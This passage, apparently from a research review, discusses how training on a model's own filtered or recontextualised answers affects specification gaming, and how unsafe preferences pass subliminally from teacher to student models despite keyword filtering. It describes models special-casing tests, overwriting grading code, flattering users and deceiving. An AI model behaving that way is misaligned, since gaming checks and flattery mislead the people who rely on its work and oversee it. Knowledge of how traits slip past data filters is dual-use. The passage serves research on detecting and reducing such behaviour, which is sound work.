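Readers of the post raised several objections:

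- **The labels.** A language model judged which answers were honest, and it could have missed some special cases. The researchers replied that they had checked many answers by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
- **The sample.** With 146 examples and one type of coding problem, it is unclear how general the effect is. Nor did the researchers test what happens when they train on the programs without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning is responsible.
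- **The comparison.** The post reports that the honest answers led to nearly as much gaming as ordinary training on answers that all gamed the tests. But that ordinary training kept the instruction, so the model may have learned to game the tests mainly when told to.

The last objection seems right, and it weakens the most striking comparison in the post, but it does not affect the finding that gaming rose above its original level. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models game their tests.

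### Reversing the prompts

If removing a bad instruction after the model has answered makes the model worse, the opposite change might make it better. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) tests this idea. The model answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour. The developer scores the answers as usual, then trains the model on them as if the prompt had allowed the misbehaviour or even asked for it.

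A good answer then becomes an example of behaving well despite having permission not to. A bad answer that earned a high score becomes an example of following a request, so the model should be less likely to repeat it when nobody asks. The method reduced special-casing of wrong tests, overwriting of the grading code, flattery, and writing to the grading criteria at the expense of quality, even though the scoring rule in each case stayed as flawed as before.

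The difference between the two prompts seems essential. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini learned to exploit a flawed score whenever both stages used the same prompt, even one that discouraged exploiting it.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a related method on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could cheat by changing the code that checks its answer. Two models trained under a prompt that pointed to the loophole cheated nearly 100% of the time with that prompt and almost never without it. This training rewarded cheating, yet it produced less of a cheating habit than training on honest answers did in the GPT-4o-mini experiment.

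| Prompt when producing answers | Prompt when training | Effect without special instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages gaming | Neutral | More gaming, although the answers were honest |
| Discourages gaming | Permits gaming | Less gaming than with ordinary training |
| Permits gaming | Permits gaming | Almost no gaming, although the answers gamed the check |

Recontextualisation can make a model slightly worse at following instructions, because it trains the model on answers that don't do what the prompt asked. It also helps less when the scoring is already good. In one test with a fairly reliable lie detector, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4% of answers, while recontextualisation cut it only to 6.0%. With a weaker detector, recontextualisation appeared to work well, but the researchers later found that irrelevant prompts worked about as well, because of a side effect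 of the training algorithm.

### Traits with no visible trace

In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, a careful reader could have spotted the suspicious reasoning. Subliminal learning is harder to detect because the data contain no visible sign of the trait. In the standard example, described in *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model instructed to prefer owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Most studies use a teacher and student that started as the same model.

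Abilities can also pass to the student in this way. In one experiment, a teacher learned an arbitrary numerical rule, and the student's training material had digits and related words removed. The student's answers still explained 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. The student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words, which contain more information than the chosen words alone. Ordinary rejection sampling uses only the chosen words, so it may pass on less.

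*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to agents. The researchers gave a teacher a preference for a particular unsafe action and recorded its runs on safe tasks that did not call for that action. They removed runs containing suspicious keywords and trained a student on the rest, but the student still picked up the preference. Keyword filters are weak, but filtering for success would work no better here, because the runs were successful attempts at safe tasks.

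The trait can even pass through the selection itself. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student writes all of its own training text, and a judge model only scores how likely it would have been to write the same text. Training on these scores gave the student the judge's trait, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the differences between judges' scores. This matters for projects that use a model as the filter, such as *daVinci-Agency*, although its judge scores whether code works rather than how likely the text is.

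Africa and Mani (2026) planned to include subliminal learning in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study of several kinds of misbehaviour, but dropped it. Fewer than 20% of their 25 training runs raised the preference for owls by more than five percentage points. They describe 50 training examples that ask for a favourite animal and give the answer "owl", so their data stated the preference openly, unlike the data in the original experiment. Their result shows that the effect is not automatic, but the different set-up makes it weak evidence against the original finding.

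### Which properties does an outcome filter select?

The formula for success conditioning also applies to any property of a run, with pass rates in place of success rates. In the following invented example, 60% of all runs pass the check.

| Property of the run | Share of all runs | Pass rate | Share of kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a serious bug | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Games the tests | 10% | 100% | 17% |
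| Reads irrelevant files | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Flatters the user | 30% | 60% | 30% |

Filtering for success makes bugs that the tests can detect less common and gaming that they can't detect more common. Properties that don't affect the chance of passing stay as common as the model and prompt that produced the runs made them. Wasted steps, for example, stay about as common as before if the model being trained produced the runs under the same prompt. Training on runs from a different model or prompt can teach the model habits it never had.

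Africa and Mani study methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. They prove that this selection makes misalignment more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and less common if they are less likely to be. Sampling more answers strengthens the effect in both cases. Before training, developers can check whether answers with the trait they are worried about tend to score higher.

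In experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, the relationship was usually weak, yet training often changed behaviour a great deal. Training on a single answer per prompt, which involves no selection, reduced gaming about as much as training on answers chosen from several. Training on a model's own answers therefore changes its behaviour even without selection, and the formula does not capture this effect.

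Flattery, by contrast, barely changed when the model was trained on unselected answers, falling by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but rose by 4.2 points when it was trained on the answers in which it was most confident. Rejection sampling with a separate reward model also reduced gaming and increased flattery. The same filter can therefore improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another, and the pass rate alone would not show this. Africa and Mani recommend testing for misbehaviour both before and after this kind of training.
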